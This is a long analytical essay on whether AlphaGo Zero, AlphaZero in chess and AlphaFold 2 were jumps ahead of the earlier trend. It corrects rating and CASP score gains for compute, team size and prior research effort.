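When applying these rates, one has to avoid counting hardware twice. The old trend of 200 Elo a year already includes the benefit of ordinary hardware growth. A consistent formula removes the software trend and the compute gain separately:

points above trend = (E₁ − E₀) − s × t − k × log₁₀(C₁ ÷ C₀)

E₀ and E₁ are the old and new ratings, s is the yearly gain from software, and t is the number of years. On Grace's split, s is about 100 points. Subtracting five years of software progress from AlphaGo Zero's 3,200 points leaves 2,700. Runtime compute would have added another 500 points if it had followed its old trend. Subtracting those leaves 2,200, which corresponds to Christiano's eleven years.

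His two years for runtime hardware, or 400 points, must therefore be in addition to ordinary growth. At 246 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, 400 points correspond to about 42 times the runtime compute that the old trend would have provided, or about 16 times at Grace's higher rate. With this correction, the lead is 1,800 points.

Those 1,800 points equal nine years of progress at the full earlier rate, but eighteen years at the rate of software progress alone. Correcting for compute can therefore increase the number of years while reducing the number of points. The nine-year figure is comparable to AI Impacts' results, because its researchers also divide by the full earlier rate.

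Christiano's correction covers only runtime compute. AlphaGo Zero's training took roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days, compared with 2 to 5 for the original AlphaGo. At the rate Jones found in Hex, that difference would add about 1,270 to 1,460 Elo, or six to seven years of progress at the earlier pace. This estimate is rough at best, because nobody has shown that the Hex rate holds for Go, and the figure for the original AlphaGo leaves out its self-play games.

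More training can also reduce the compute a program needs during play. In Hex, a program trained with ten times the compute reached the same strength with about a fifteenth of the runtime compute. AlphaGo Zero needed only four TPUs during a game partly because DeepMind had used so much compute in training, so a correction based on runtime compute alone misses a large part of the resources.

### Staff and money

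Grace had little data on how many people worked on each problem. She suggested assuming that staffing stays roughly stable over a few years and tentatively attributing any jump to something else. Thompson and colleagues made a similar choice. They began with a production function, an economist's formula that relates output to inputs:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × IT^γ

Y is output, L is labour, K is ordinary capital, IT is computing power and A covers everything else, including better algorithms. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Thompson and colleagues then dropped changes in labour and ordinary capital, on the assumption that these grow slowly compared with computing power. Their example was the American weather agency, whose staff fell from nearly 13,000 in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015. The assumption fails for Go, because DeepMind's team was much larger than earlier ones.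 Following Grace's rule would have excluded the larger team as an explanation for AlphaGo's jump from the start.

A simple model can put staff back in. Suppose that strength rises with the logarithm of cumulative effort, H, in person-years:

E = a + b × log₂(H)

Here a is a constant and b is the gain from each doubling of effort. The inputs in this example are illustrative. If software added 100 Elo a year while cumulative effort doubled every five years, each doubling would be worth 500 Elo. To rise 2,000 Elo above the trend, a new team would need four extra doublings, or sixteen times the effort.

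The answer changes enormously with the two assumptions, as the next table shows.

| Yearly software gain | Effort doubled every 3 years | Every 5 years | Every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Elo | 10,000 times the effort | 256 times | 16 times |
| 100 Elo | 100 times | 16 times | 4 times |
| 150 Elo | 22 times | 6 times | 2.5 times |

If effort had hardly grown, the model divides all past software progress among very few doublings of effort, so each doubling looks extremely valuable. Some of that progress may have come from other work, such as research on image recognition.

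Plausible estimates of person-years can narrow the range a little. Suppose that by 2017 projects like the fourteen on Grace's list were together putting in ten person-years annually, and that their cumulative effort had been doubling every five years. That effort would total about 72 person-years. If DeepMind had 17 or 18 people on Go for four years, it added about 70. Cumulative effort would then have nearly doubled, which would account for about 490 Elo at 500 Elo per doubling.

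That calculation treats the whole field as one project whose members share everything they learn. If each programmer instead worked alone and learned nothing from the others, the best program would rest on about 7 person-years of work. DeepMind's 70 would then multiply the effort almost eleven times, which is worth about 1,710 Elo. AlphaGo Zero's lead after the runtime correction was 1,800 points. Correcting for the extra effort reduces it to 1,310 points, or six and a half years, if programmers share everything, and to 90 points, or about half a year, if they share nothing.

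The real situation was somewhere between these extremes. Programmers shared their most important advance, Coulom's tree search, and DeepMind drew on published research and experienced staff, so the assumption of no sharing is hard to defend. But people working separately on fourteen programs must also have repeated much of each other's work.

Replacing the logarithm with another reasonable curve would usually change the correction little for a jump of a stone or two, but a lot for one as large as AlphaGo Zero's. If each curve is set to give 100 Elo a year just before the new team arrives, the team can gain 300 extra points with 3 years' worth of the old field's effort when every person-year adds the same amount, 3.3 when strength rises with the square root of effort, and 3.7 when it rises with the logarithm. For 2,000 extra points, the figures are 20, 34 and 108.

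If the groups in the field shared their progress, DeepMind's assumed 70 person-years equal seven years of the whole field's effort, and the three curves give gains of 700, 580 and 490 Elo. If they shared nothing, the same 70 person-years equal 70 years of one programmer's effort, and the gains range from 1,710 to 7,000 Elo. The estimated gain therefore depends more on how much the groups learned from each other than on the shape of the curve.

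The production function offers another check, because it assumes diminishing returns, with exponents below one. If the output is a program's odds of winning, an exponent of exactly one means that doubling the effort doubles the odds, which adds 120 Elo. A toy model that Christiano brought to Jones's attention gives the same result. Each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws wins two games in three. Jones applied the model to compute, but one can also think of each person-year as a draw from a pool of possible designs.

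At 120 Elo per doubling, DeepMind's staff would account for about 120 points with full sharing and 410 with none. This is only a rough guide, because Thompson and colleagues did not estimate the exponent for labour and economists designed the function for goods, not games. Still, it suggests the illustrative 500 points per doubling may be much too high.

The kind of work matters as well as the amount. People with long experience of Go developed AlphaGo's policy and value networks for this project. Brundage wrote that AlphaGo would have needed less adjustment if DeepMind had achieved the same result by applying DQN, its existing program for learning Atari video games, to Go. He added that methods designed for one game may still prove useful elsewhere, in which case the effort produced more than a Go program.

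Subtracting funding as well as staff and processors would count the same resources twice, because money buys both. Funding figures are more useful where records of staff and hardware are missing. Shulman agreed with Christiano about the earlier trend and wrote that DeepMind had enormously increased spending on Go software, though he gave no amounts. He recalled betting on AlphaGo to beat Lee Sedol largely because of this analysis. A bet made before the match is better evidence than an explanation after it, but Shulman had also extrapolated from the version that played Fan Hui and considered when DeepMind would choose to arrange a match.

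### Why the corrections don't add up

These calculations subtract compute, staff and methods separately, although the value of each depends on the others. Brundage wanted to see an older program run on a cluster like AlphaGo's, and Grace's exchange rate allows a guess at the result. The largest version of AlphaGo had 1,920 CPUs, sixty times as many as Crazy Stone. That is about six doublings, so Crazy Stone would have gained at most 590 Elo. It would probably have gained less, because each doubling helps less than the last and programs lose efficiency when they run across many machines.

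Such a gain would have closed less than half of the 1,239-point gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo. AlphaGo's 280 GPUs would have helped Crazy Stone little, because it had no neural networks to run on them.

One can also make the same two changes in the opposite order. Replacing Crazy Stone with AlphaGo on a single machine gains 961 points, and moving AlphaGo to the large cluster then gains 278. Hardware therefore accounts for about 22 per cent of the gap if the method changes first, and up to 48 per cent if the hardware changes first. The single machine also had more hardware than Crazy Stone, so the 22 per cent omits part of hardware's contribution. Neither order is the correct one, so a correction should give the range.

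The later gains show the same problem. AlphaGo Zero was rated about 2,045 points above the version that beat Fan Hui. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design added more than 1,200 points when the networks were trained on the same games. At the Hex rate, extra training compute would account for another 1,270 to 1,460. The two estimates total at least 2,470 points, more than the entire gain. The Hex rate may be too high for Go, but even so the two effects probably overlap somewhat, because a better network can gain more from the same extra training.

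A new method can also be measured by the compute it replaces. In one experiment Grace describes, the strong program MoGo matched the weaker FatMan with only 64 rollouts per move against FatMan's 1,024, so at this level MoGo's method was worth sixteen times the rollouts. By the same reasoning, Crazy Stone would have needed almost 800 times its computing power to match the single-machine version of AlphaGo, even if every doubling had continued to add 100 points. At the rate Thompson and colleagues found, it would have needed about 8,000 times. Both multiples are far outside the range of the experiments, so they mainly show that more hardware could not realistically have replaced the new method.

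The correction can also go too far. Every jump has causes, and if staff, processors, skill and even the staff's ideas all count as resources, no advance can ever exceed the resource-corrected trend. A loosely chosen exchange rate between resources and Elo can also hide a real jump. In the example with full sharing, valuing a doubling at 1,840 Elo instead of 500 would account for the entire remaining lead.

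To guard against this, one should take exchange rates from data that predate the jump and test them on other cases. The correction for runtime compute roughly meets this standard because Grace's experiments date from before AlphaGo. The correction for staff does not, because nobody had measured how much doubling the effort improved Go programs.

How much to correct also depends on the purpose. Someone forecasting the best Go score in 2014 should have included everything DeepMind was likely to bring to the problem, even the skill of its researchers. But programs should be compared on equal hardware to find out whether AlphaGo used a better method. In that comparison, DeepMind's two networks added 1,433 points on a single machine, so this gain did not come from the size of the cluster.

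### Cheaper programs with the same method

Later Go programs help show how much the resources mattered once the method was public. Volunteers lent their computers to train Leela Zero, an open-source program based on the AlphaGo Zero paper. Facebook trained its own version, ELF OpenGo, on thousands of GPUs for about two weeks. In 2019 David Wu reported that his program KataGo had overtaken ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, using about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's computation. KataGo's training took at most 570 GPU-days, compared with about 1,450 for the original AlphaGo, although Wu's GPUs were faster.

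KataGo learned from self-play, as AlphaGo Zero had, but Wu improved the training process and the network. At 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, a fiftyfold reduction in the compute needed is equivalent to about 850 points. That gain came from better methods, so a project far smaller than DeepMind's could make large advances in Go after 2017, once it had a published method to start from.

Jones's Hex project cost even less. His fastest program learned to play almost perfectly on a 9×9 board in under three hours on one GPU, and training all the networks took about 500 GPU-hours on rented machines. But the compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. If that pattern continued, an 11×11 board would need about 50 times as much compute as a 9×9 board, and a 19×19 board, the size used in Go, would need nearly 300 million times as much. Perfect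 play is a much higher standard than beating people, but the low cost of success on a small board is still weak evidence of what a strong program would cost on a full-sized one.

These later developers didn't have to discover that the method would work, because DeepMind had already run the failed experiments and shown that self-play could produce a superhuman program. The cost of a copy therefore understates what the original required. Tian and Zhu's darkforest is better evidence of what a small team could do before DeepMind published its results. It caught up with the best existing programs but had no equivalent of AlphaGo's value network.

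## Chess: the same method in a field with decades of effort

Adjusting the Go result for team size required guessing how much difference a larger team makes, but chess allows a check without that guess. In December 2017 DeepMind published AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, and applied it to chess with huge computing power. The company and the method were almost the same as in Go, but people had been writing chess programs since the 1950s, and several strong programs were competing for first place. If the small amount of prior effort on Go explains much of AlphaGo's jump, the jump in chess should be far smaller.

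When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo in 2021, Christiano asked Yudkowsky how he pictured a graph of chess programs' strength over time. Yudkowsky expected the slope to jump a bit for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, then level off, then jump again for DeepMind's programs. He added that he had no strong opinion.

### The Swedish rating list

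The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rates chess programs by playing them against each other on standard computers, in thousands of games at tournament speed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used the best rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The ratings followed a straight line, with no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress. Grace had earlier put progress at about 50 Elo a year between 1985 and 2007.

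In 2008, SSDF moved its list to computers with double the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. At the same time, Deep Rybka 3 replaced Rybka 2.3.1 as the leader. On CCRL and CEGT, two rating lists that kept their hardware, the best single-processor program gained 87 and 107 points that year, according to rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*. At 50 Elo a year, that is about two years of progress in one, so Rybka 3 by itself was only about a year ahead of trend. The new computers added the equivalent of another 2.4 years of progress.

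A list like this leaves out any machine that doesn't run on standard hardware and any research system its owner never releases. It also turns the steady growth of computing power into steps, because SSDF changes computers only occasionally. Later steps were smaller. Three programs in the SSDF (2019) list were rated on both the 2008 computers and a newer, faster model, and they gained between 13 and 37 points from the change.

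### Deep Blue

Deep Blue is the clearest case of a large organisation putting unusual resources into chess. The work began at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, and part of the team moved to IBM in 1989 and 1990 (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). The paper has three authors and thanks fourteen other people, including four grandmasters who prepared the machine's openings. These seventeen people make a group about the size of the AlphaGo team, though some of the fourteen probably helped only occasionally.

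The team designed a chip that only searched chess positions and scored them, using about 8,000 features of the position. The 1996 machine had 216 of these chips and lost to Kasparov 4 to 2. For the 1997 rematch, IBM built an improved chip and used 480 of them. The new machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second during its longer searches and won 3.5 to 2.5.

Deep Blue played too few games to be rated reliably. The full 1996 machine played six games under tournament conditions, and the evidence for its successor's strength comes mainly from six more. A score of 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo over the opponent, but with so few games the error is well over a hundred points in either direction. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) notes that winning the match doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

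One can still make a rough comparison with the trend. The first program on the Swedish list to pass Kasparov's record rating of 2851 was Rybka 1.2, with 2902 in 2006. Subtracting 50 points a year gives about 2450 for the best listed program in 1997. If Deep Blue was as good as Kasparov at his peak, it was about 400 points, or eight years, ahead of programs on standard computers. This may overstate Deep Blue's strength, and points on the Swedish list may not match points among human players.

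Deep Blue gained its eight-year lead over a series of machines. Its predecessors already used special chips, and one of them, Deep Thought, had beaten a grandmaster in tournament play in 1988. The first machine in the series searched 50,000 positions a second in 1986 and Deep Blue searched 100 to 200 million in 1997, so the speed roughly doubled every year. Between 1991 and 1997 it rose by a factor of 25 to 30. Grace reports a rule of thumb from chess forums that doubling the processor speed adds 60 Elo, which would make the increase worth 280 to 290 points, or just under 50 a year. That is about the rate on the Swedish list. Better evaluation must have added something, but speed alone would have kept IBM's machines a roughly constant distance ahead of the commercial programs. Brundage had this situation in mind when he proposed a separate state of the art for each level of resources.

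The lead from special hardware was also temporary. Hsu (1999) estimated in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that a single chip made with a newer manufacturing process could calculate faster than the whole 1997 machine.

### AlphaZero's match with Stockfish

By 2016 the open-source program Stockfish was one of the strongest in chess. Like Deep Blue, it scored a position by adding up weighted features that people had chosen, such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety. It combined this score with alpha-beta search, a way of looking ahead that skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move.

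In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) replaced both parts with AlphaGo Zero's neural network and tree search. They made few changes. The network now predicted the expected result of a game, since chess has draws, and training no longer relied on the symmetry of the Go board. They updated a single network continuously, whereas AlphaGo Zero had replaced its best player only when a new one beat it by a clear margin. They used nearly the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). With 5,000 of Google's TPUs producing games, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training.

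DeepMind then had the finished AlphaZero play 100 games against Stockfish. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been much better at selecting which ones to examine.

Chess programmers disputed whether the conditions were fair. Stockfish ran 64 search threads but had only one gigabyte for its hash table, the memory where a program stores positions it has already examined to avoid searching them again. That many threads fill such a small table quickly. Each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time on easy moves for hard ones. The programs also ran on different kinds of hardware, with AlphaZero using four TPUs.

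The version of Stockfish was also a year old, which is the only objection whose effect can be estimated from the rating lists. According to rebel13.nl's figures for four processors, the best program gained 37 points on CCRL and 10 on CEGT during 2017. AlphaZero's lead over the best conventional program of its own year would therefore have been roughly 60 to 90 points instead of 100.

At 50 Elo a year, a lead of 100 points equals two years of progress. About one year had passed since Stockfish's 2016 title, so AlphaZero was about one year ahead of trend. The dispute over the conditions could only lower that figure, because any handicap to Stockfish would have inflated AlphaZero's lead.

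### Neural evaluation in Stockfish

AlphaZero never appeared on the public lists, so the new method reached them through other programs. One was Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source program built on AlphaZero's approach. Another was Stockfish. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that in August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that could replace the hand-made scoring formula, but kept the alpha-beta search. A chess move changes only a few squares, so the program recalculates only part of the network after each move, which makes it fast enough for an ordinary processor. Shogi programmers had invented the technique, and volunteers adapted it and trained the first chess networks on millions of positions that a moderately deep search had already scored.

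The developers tested the network against the old formula. It gained 93 Elo in 60,000 very fast games on one thread and 89 Elo in 40,000 slower games on eight threads. Both versions ran on the same kind of machine, so these gains came from the method and not from faster computers. When Stockfish 12 came out, Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reported an estimated lead of 130 points over Stockfish 11.

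AI Impacts' series stopped in 2018, and Christiano thought in 2021 that the Swedish list had only just reached the first neural evaluations. He wanted at least one more data point before judging their effect. Several now exist, but they differ. The best single-processor program gained 38 points on CCRL in 2020, an ordinary year's gain, but 125 on CEGT. The gain on the Swedish list is even smaller than on CCRL, with Stockfish 12 only 19 points above Stockfish 11 in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022), which is within the margin of error.

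Much of the disagreement comes from how the lists treat draws, as Larry Kaufman, one of the developers of the program Komodo, explained in the discussion that followed Schröder's *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021* (2021). CCRL calculates ratings with BayesElo, which compresses differences more as draws become more common. Kaufman thought it might be cutting recent gains by as much as half. CEGT uses a method closer to the normal Elo formula. But Kaufman had also tested programs of many different strengths against Lc0 and found gaps between them about a third smaller than on the lists. Ratings from games between similar programs may therefore exaggerate progress even when the formula is sound.

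The next table converts each gain into years of progress by dividing it by the earlier yearly gain. For CCRL and CEGT, that yearly gain is the average on the same list from 2006 to 2019. For the other rows, it is 50 Elo.

| Comparison | Source of the ratings | Elo gain | Earlier yearly gain | Years passed | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero and the 2016 Stockfish | DeepMind's match | 100 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
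| Best program, 2019 and 2020 | CCRL | 38 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Best program, 2019 and 2020 | CEGT | 125 | 46 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Stockfish 11 and Stockfish 12 | Estimate reported by Doggers | 130 | 50 | Under 1 | About 2 |
| Stockfish 11 and Stockfish 12 | Swedish list | 19 | 50 | Under 1 | 0 |

The gain grew as developers improved the networks. Stockfish's team reported that version 14, released in 2021, was at least 400 Elo stronger than the 2016 version, or about 80 points a year. For that release, the Lc0 team had shared billions of positions scored by its own program. The developers deleted the old formula in August 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish's documentation as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. That equals five years of progress in three, so even the full effect of neural evaluation was only about two years ahead of trend. Christiano's figure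 for AlphaGo Zero was eleven years ahead, before he corrected for hardware.

### Other reasons for the smaller jump

The prior-effort argument predicts this difference between the two games, but draws could explain some of it by shrinking the measured leads in chess. In the eight-thread test of Stockfish's network, 61 per cent of the games were drawn. The network won 12,756 of the decisive games and lost 2,677, which would be a lead of 271 Elo without the draws, instead of 89 with them. The same calculation gives no finite lead for AlphaZero, because it won every decisive game against Stockfish. If its lead were also tripled, to 300 points, it would have been five years ahead of trend, still less than half of Christiano's figure for Go. Tripling is probably too much, because draws also reduced the earlier gains that set the trend, though by less.

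The Swedish list has become a poor measure for the same reason. *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) lists Stockfish 11 first, with a rating of 3558. Three and a half years later, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023) lists Lc0 first, with 3586. At the old rate, that 28-point rise would have taken about half a year, while developers were measuring gains of hundreds of points in their own tests during this period.

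Chess also suited conventional programs better than Go did. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that hand-made scoring rules worked in chess and shogi but not in Go. Go suited neural networks. Silver and colleagues point out that its rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend on neighbouring points, which matches how AlphaGo's networks process an image of the position. In chess, pawns move differently depending on their row, and a queen can cross the whole board at once. On this account, AlphaGo gained a lot over earlier Go programs and AlphaZero gained little in chess because only chess already had a program, Stockfish, with a good evaluation.

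DeepMind's results in shogi help distinguish between these explanations. The rules of shogi are no better suited to neural networks than those of chess, and its best programs used the same kind of search as Stockfish. Yet AlphaZero beat Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, a lead of about 400 Elo. The success of conventional search therefore can't be the whole reason for the small gap in chess. Unlike chess, shogi has few draws. Its programs had also only recently begun to beat human champions, whereas Silver and colleagues call chess the most widely studied domain in the history of AI. The shogi result fits the prior-effort argument, but it fits an explanation based on draws equally well. Without a yearly trend for shogi programs, nobody can convert the 400 points into years of progress.

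Yudkowsky remarked that DeepMind was aiming for generality and not for the strongest possible chess program, and the paper supports this. The team tuned almost nothing for chess. It stopped training after 700,000 steps, and a footnote says that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero had trained for 100 times as long. A project devoted to chess alone would surely have produced a stronger program, so AlphaZero's 100 points understate what DeepMind could have done. But the teams behind Lc0 and Stockfish cared most about strength, and after several years of work neither was far ahead of the other. The top five entries on the Swedish list of December 2022 were within four points of each other, and they included both Lc0's large network on a graphics processor and Stockfish's small one on an ordinary chip.

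The effect of prior effort is still hard to separate from the nature of the game. Decades of work on chess produced strong programs because programmers could write down much of what makes a position good, test each addition, and keep it if the program won more games. The same amount of work of this kind on Go might have achieved much less. Chess is therefore good evidence that a new method causes a smaller jump where existing programs are already strong. It is weaker evidence that AlphaGo's jump would have been small if more people had worked on Go, unless some of them had turned to neural networks earlier, as Tian and Zhu did in 2015.

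## AlphaFold: a jump in a field with many research groups

When DeepMind began predicting the shapes of proteins, dozens of research groups were already working on the problem, and some had spent decades on it. In that respect the field was more like chess than Go. If only the amount of prior effort mattered, DeepMind's gain should have been small, as AlphaZero's was in chess. Its first program, AlphaFold, made a fairly modest gain in 2018. But in 2020 AlphaFold 2 did so much better than every other method that the organisers of the field's main test declared the problem solved for single protein chains.

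### The problem and the blind test

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, or structure. The structure largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring the structure can take years of laboratory work. According to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), databases then held about 180 million sequences but only about 170,000 measured structures. In 1972, the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the sequence should fully determine the structure, so predicting it from the sequence should be possible in principle. But Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein has about 10^300 possible structures, too many to try one by one.

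Researchers have tested their methods since 1994 in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. John Moult of the University of Maryland and his colleagues started it because some predictors who reported successes might have already known the structures, as Lupas, Pereira and colleagues explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). Every two years, the organisers send out sequences of proteins with unpublished structures. Groups have about three weeks to return their predictions, and the assessors don't know which group made which. The hardest targets, in a category called free modelling, have no detectable relative among the known structures. Most targets, even in the easier category, are harder than an average newly measured protein, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*.

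The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it as the average of four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of its measured position, and the other three percentages use limits of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. A prediction that places 40 per cent of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 60 per cent within 2, 80 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8 therefore scores 70. Lupas and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 round, give a rough guide to the scores. Random models score about 20, and models with the right overall shape score about 50. Above 80 the details are increasingly correct, and above 95 a model is as accurate as one built from experimental data.

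### Scores before and after DeepMind

Progress on the hardest targets was slow for most of CASP's history. After the second round, one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Groups improved mainly by finding more distant relatives of a protein and copying their structures, which doesn't work when no relative can be found.

Researchers made progress by using evolutionary data. Biologists can line up the sequences of related proteins from many species. If two positions tend to mutate together, the amino acids there probably touch in the folded protein. From around 2010, better statistical methods let researchers separate direct contacts from indirect links. Jinbo Xu's group then used deep neural networks to predict the contacts more accurately.

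The table follows the history by Lupas and colleagues and *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), an account of the 2018 round by Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who competed in it. The scores for 2016 and 2018 come from *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (2018), a summary of AlQuraishi's figures by the blogger automatic-ally.

| Round | Best results on the hardest targets |
|---|---|
| CASP1, 1994 | Essentially random |
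| CASP2, 1996 | Small signs of progress |
| CASP3 to CASP5, 1998–2002 | Further gains, mainly on proteins of intermediate difficulty |
| CASP6 to CASP10, 2004–2012 | Almost no change |
| CASP11, 2014 | Slightly better |
| CASP12, 2016 | About 40 |
| CASP13, 2018 | About 58 (AlphaFold) |
| CASP14, 2020 | 87 (AlphaFold 2) |

These scores are only roughly comparable. Each round uses different proteins, and *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* notes that the proteins have tended to be substantially larger since 2014. The 2016 and 2018 figures are averages, while the 2020 figure is a median.

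AlphaFold won in 2018 by an unusually wide margin, but it produced the best model for only about a third of the targets. AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) reports that in the next round AlphaFold 2 produced the best model for 88 of 97. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 across all targets and 87 in free modelling, where the next best predictions were about 25 points lower. Only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. The organisers found the targets in this round harder than those of the previous few.

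The results were so good that one assessor wondered whether the group had cheated. Lupas and colleagues offered a test using X-ray data for a membrane protein whose structure they had failed to work out for almost a decade. A sufficiently accurate model would make the data usable. AlphaFold 2's model, which scored around 80, let them solve the structure readily. The next best models scored around 55 and were too inaccurate in their details to be much use.

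### How far ahead of trend

AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold's gain in 2018 was about 1.8 times the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016. Rounds are two years apart, so AlphaFold made about 3.6 years of progress at the earlier rate in two years, which put it about 1.6 years ahead of trend. Yang Zhang's group, which placed second, was almost exactly on trend.

The same rate can be used to estimate AlphaFold 2's lead. If the rise from 40 to 58 points represents 1.8 rounds of progress, scores had been rising by an average of 10 points per two-year round, or 5 points a year. AlphaFold 2 gained another 29 points, equal to 5.8 years of earlier progress, in one round. This put it a further 3.8 years ahead of trend.

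These answers depend heavily on the baseline. AlQuraishi considered the gain between 2014 and 2016 about as large as AlphaFold's, so by that standard AlphaFold was on trend. He also warned that scores had been flat for roughly ten years before 2012. Including those years in the trend lowers the average rate to 1.4 points a year.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | AlphaFold, years ahead | AlphaFold 2, years ahead | Both steps together |
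|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2016 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2012 to 2016 | 5 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| 2002 to 2016 | 1.4 | 11 | 18 | 29 |

Neither step exceeds AI Impacts' threshold of ten years except when measured against the longest baseline. That baseline is hard to defend as a single trend, because all the progress came in the last four of its fourteen years. The middle row is the most reasonable, but it probably understates AlphaFold 2's lead. A gain of 20 points between 2012 and 2016 would put the best average score in 2012 at about 20, no better than random, so progress was probably slower than that. Points near the top of the scale may also be harder to gain than points in the middle, since they depend on getting small details right.

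Forecasts avoid some of these problems. In 2018 AlQuraishi expected the median score to be between 70 and 90 by 2022, and expected scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2 reached that level in 2020, perhaps eight years early. He also calculated that if progress continued at the pace AlphaFold had just set, the average score on the hardest targets would reach about 85 by 2022. AlphaFold 2 was two years ahead of that projection too.

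This matters for the argument about resources because by 2020 DeepMind was no longer new to the field. AlQuraishi thought people were too optimistic after the 2018 round, since "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once" and its engineering might not bring the same benefit again. The prediction turned out to be wrong, though it was sensible for anyone who attributed the first gain to a rich newcomer.

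### Many researchers, little concentrated effort

Protein structure prediction was not a neglected problem by headcount. AlQuraishi put the number of academic researchers in the low hundreds, compared with about ten at DeepMind in 2018, and contrasted the field with Go, which had only a handful of programmers. DeepMind's team was somewhat larger if one counts every author on the papers. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* (Senior, Evans et al.) lists 19 authors for the first AlphaFold, and DeepMind named 30 for the second, after four years of work.

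A rough calculation suggests that the number of people explains very little of AlphaFold 2's lead. Suppose 200 researchers had worked on the problem for 20 years, a total of 4,000 person-years, and DeepMind had 25 people on it for four years. DeepMind would then have added 100 person-years, or 2.5 per cent. Under similar assumptions, DeepMind almost doubled the field's cumulative effort in Go. If the groups shared nothing, the increase is larger but still far smaller than in Go. A laboratory of 20 people would have put in 200 person-years over a decade, so DeepMind's 100 would increase that by half, whereas in Go the same assumption multiplied the effort by eleven.

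How those people worked may explain more. AlQuraishi thought CASP slowed academic groups down, because they guarded their ideas until each round was over and so learned from each other only once every two years. In 2018 Xu had a better way to predict distances between amino acids, and Zhang had a better program for turning contacts into a structure. AlQuraishi believed combining the two might have rivalled AlphaFold, but the groups were competing, largely in secret, while DeepMind's researchers could share results with each other all the time.

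He also said that academic laboratories employed almost no well-paid software engineers, although much of AlphaFold's success probably came from training large networks efficiently. Students and junior researchers leave after a few years, and each needs publications under their own name. AlphaFold 2's 2020 summary had 18 joint first authors, and sharing credit that widely would do little to help most academics build a career.

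There were also fewer separate attempts than groups. For the membrane protein that Lupas and colleagues used as a test, 12 of the 20 highest-ranked groups submitted the output of the same public program, sometimes with small changes. That program was tFold, run by the Chinese technology company Tencent. So DeepMind was not the only large company in the field by 2020, and corporate backing alone didn't produce a result like AlphaFold 2's.

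Drug companies had perhaps the strongest reason to invest, but AlQuraishi wrote that they had spent virtually nothing on prediction methods. Public money had gone mainly into the data that DeepMind needed. Lupas and colleagues credit decades of work and many billions of dollars in public investment with producing it. The 170,000 structures that AlphaFold 2 learned from were free to anyone, but there were few large, coordinated teams that could exploit them.

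DeepMind's advantage in computing power was smaller than one might expect. It trained the final network for a few weeks on 16 of Google's TPUs, which it considered roughly equal to 100 to 200 GPUs. If "a few weeks" means three, that is 2,100 to 4,200 GPU-days, compared with about 1,450 for the original AlphaGo on older chips. AlQuraishi called this a lot by academic standards but unsurprising for such a problem. The computing power used to run the finished program was more surprising, at 5 to 40 GPUs for hours to days per protein.

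These figures leave out the experiments before the final run, where a larger budget probably helped most. AlQuraishi's group had spent two years on a type of network similar to the one he thought DeepMind had used, and they were slowed down by how much computation it needed. A well-funded team can try more ideas in the same time, so faster experiments may account for some of what looks like a better method.

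### What was new in the two programs

The first AlphaFold built directly on the evolutionary approach. Earlier programs mostly predicted whether two amino acids touched and passed the answer to a separate, complicated folding program. AlphaFold's network predicted the probability of each possible distance between them. The team turned these probabilities into a function whose value was lowest when the distances best fitted the predictions, then adjusted the structure step by step to lower that value. DeepMind's researchers had first tried more elaborate folding methods and found halfway through the 2018 round that this simple one was enough. AlQuraishi attributed about half of the improvement to such ideas and half to the network's engineering.

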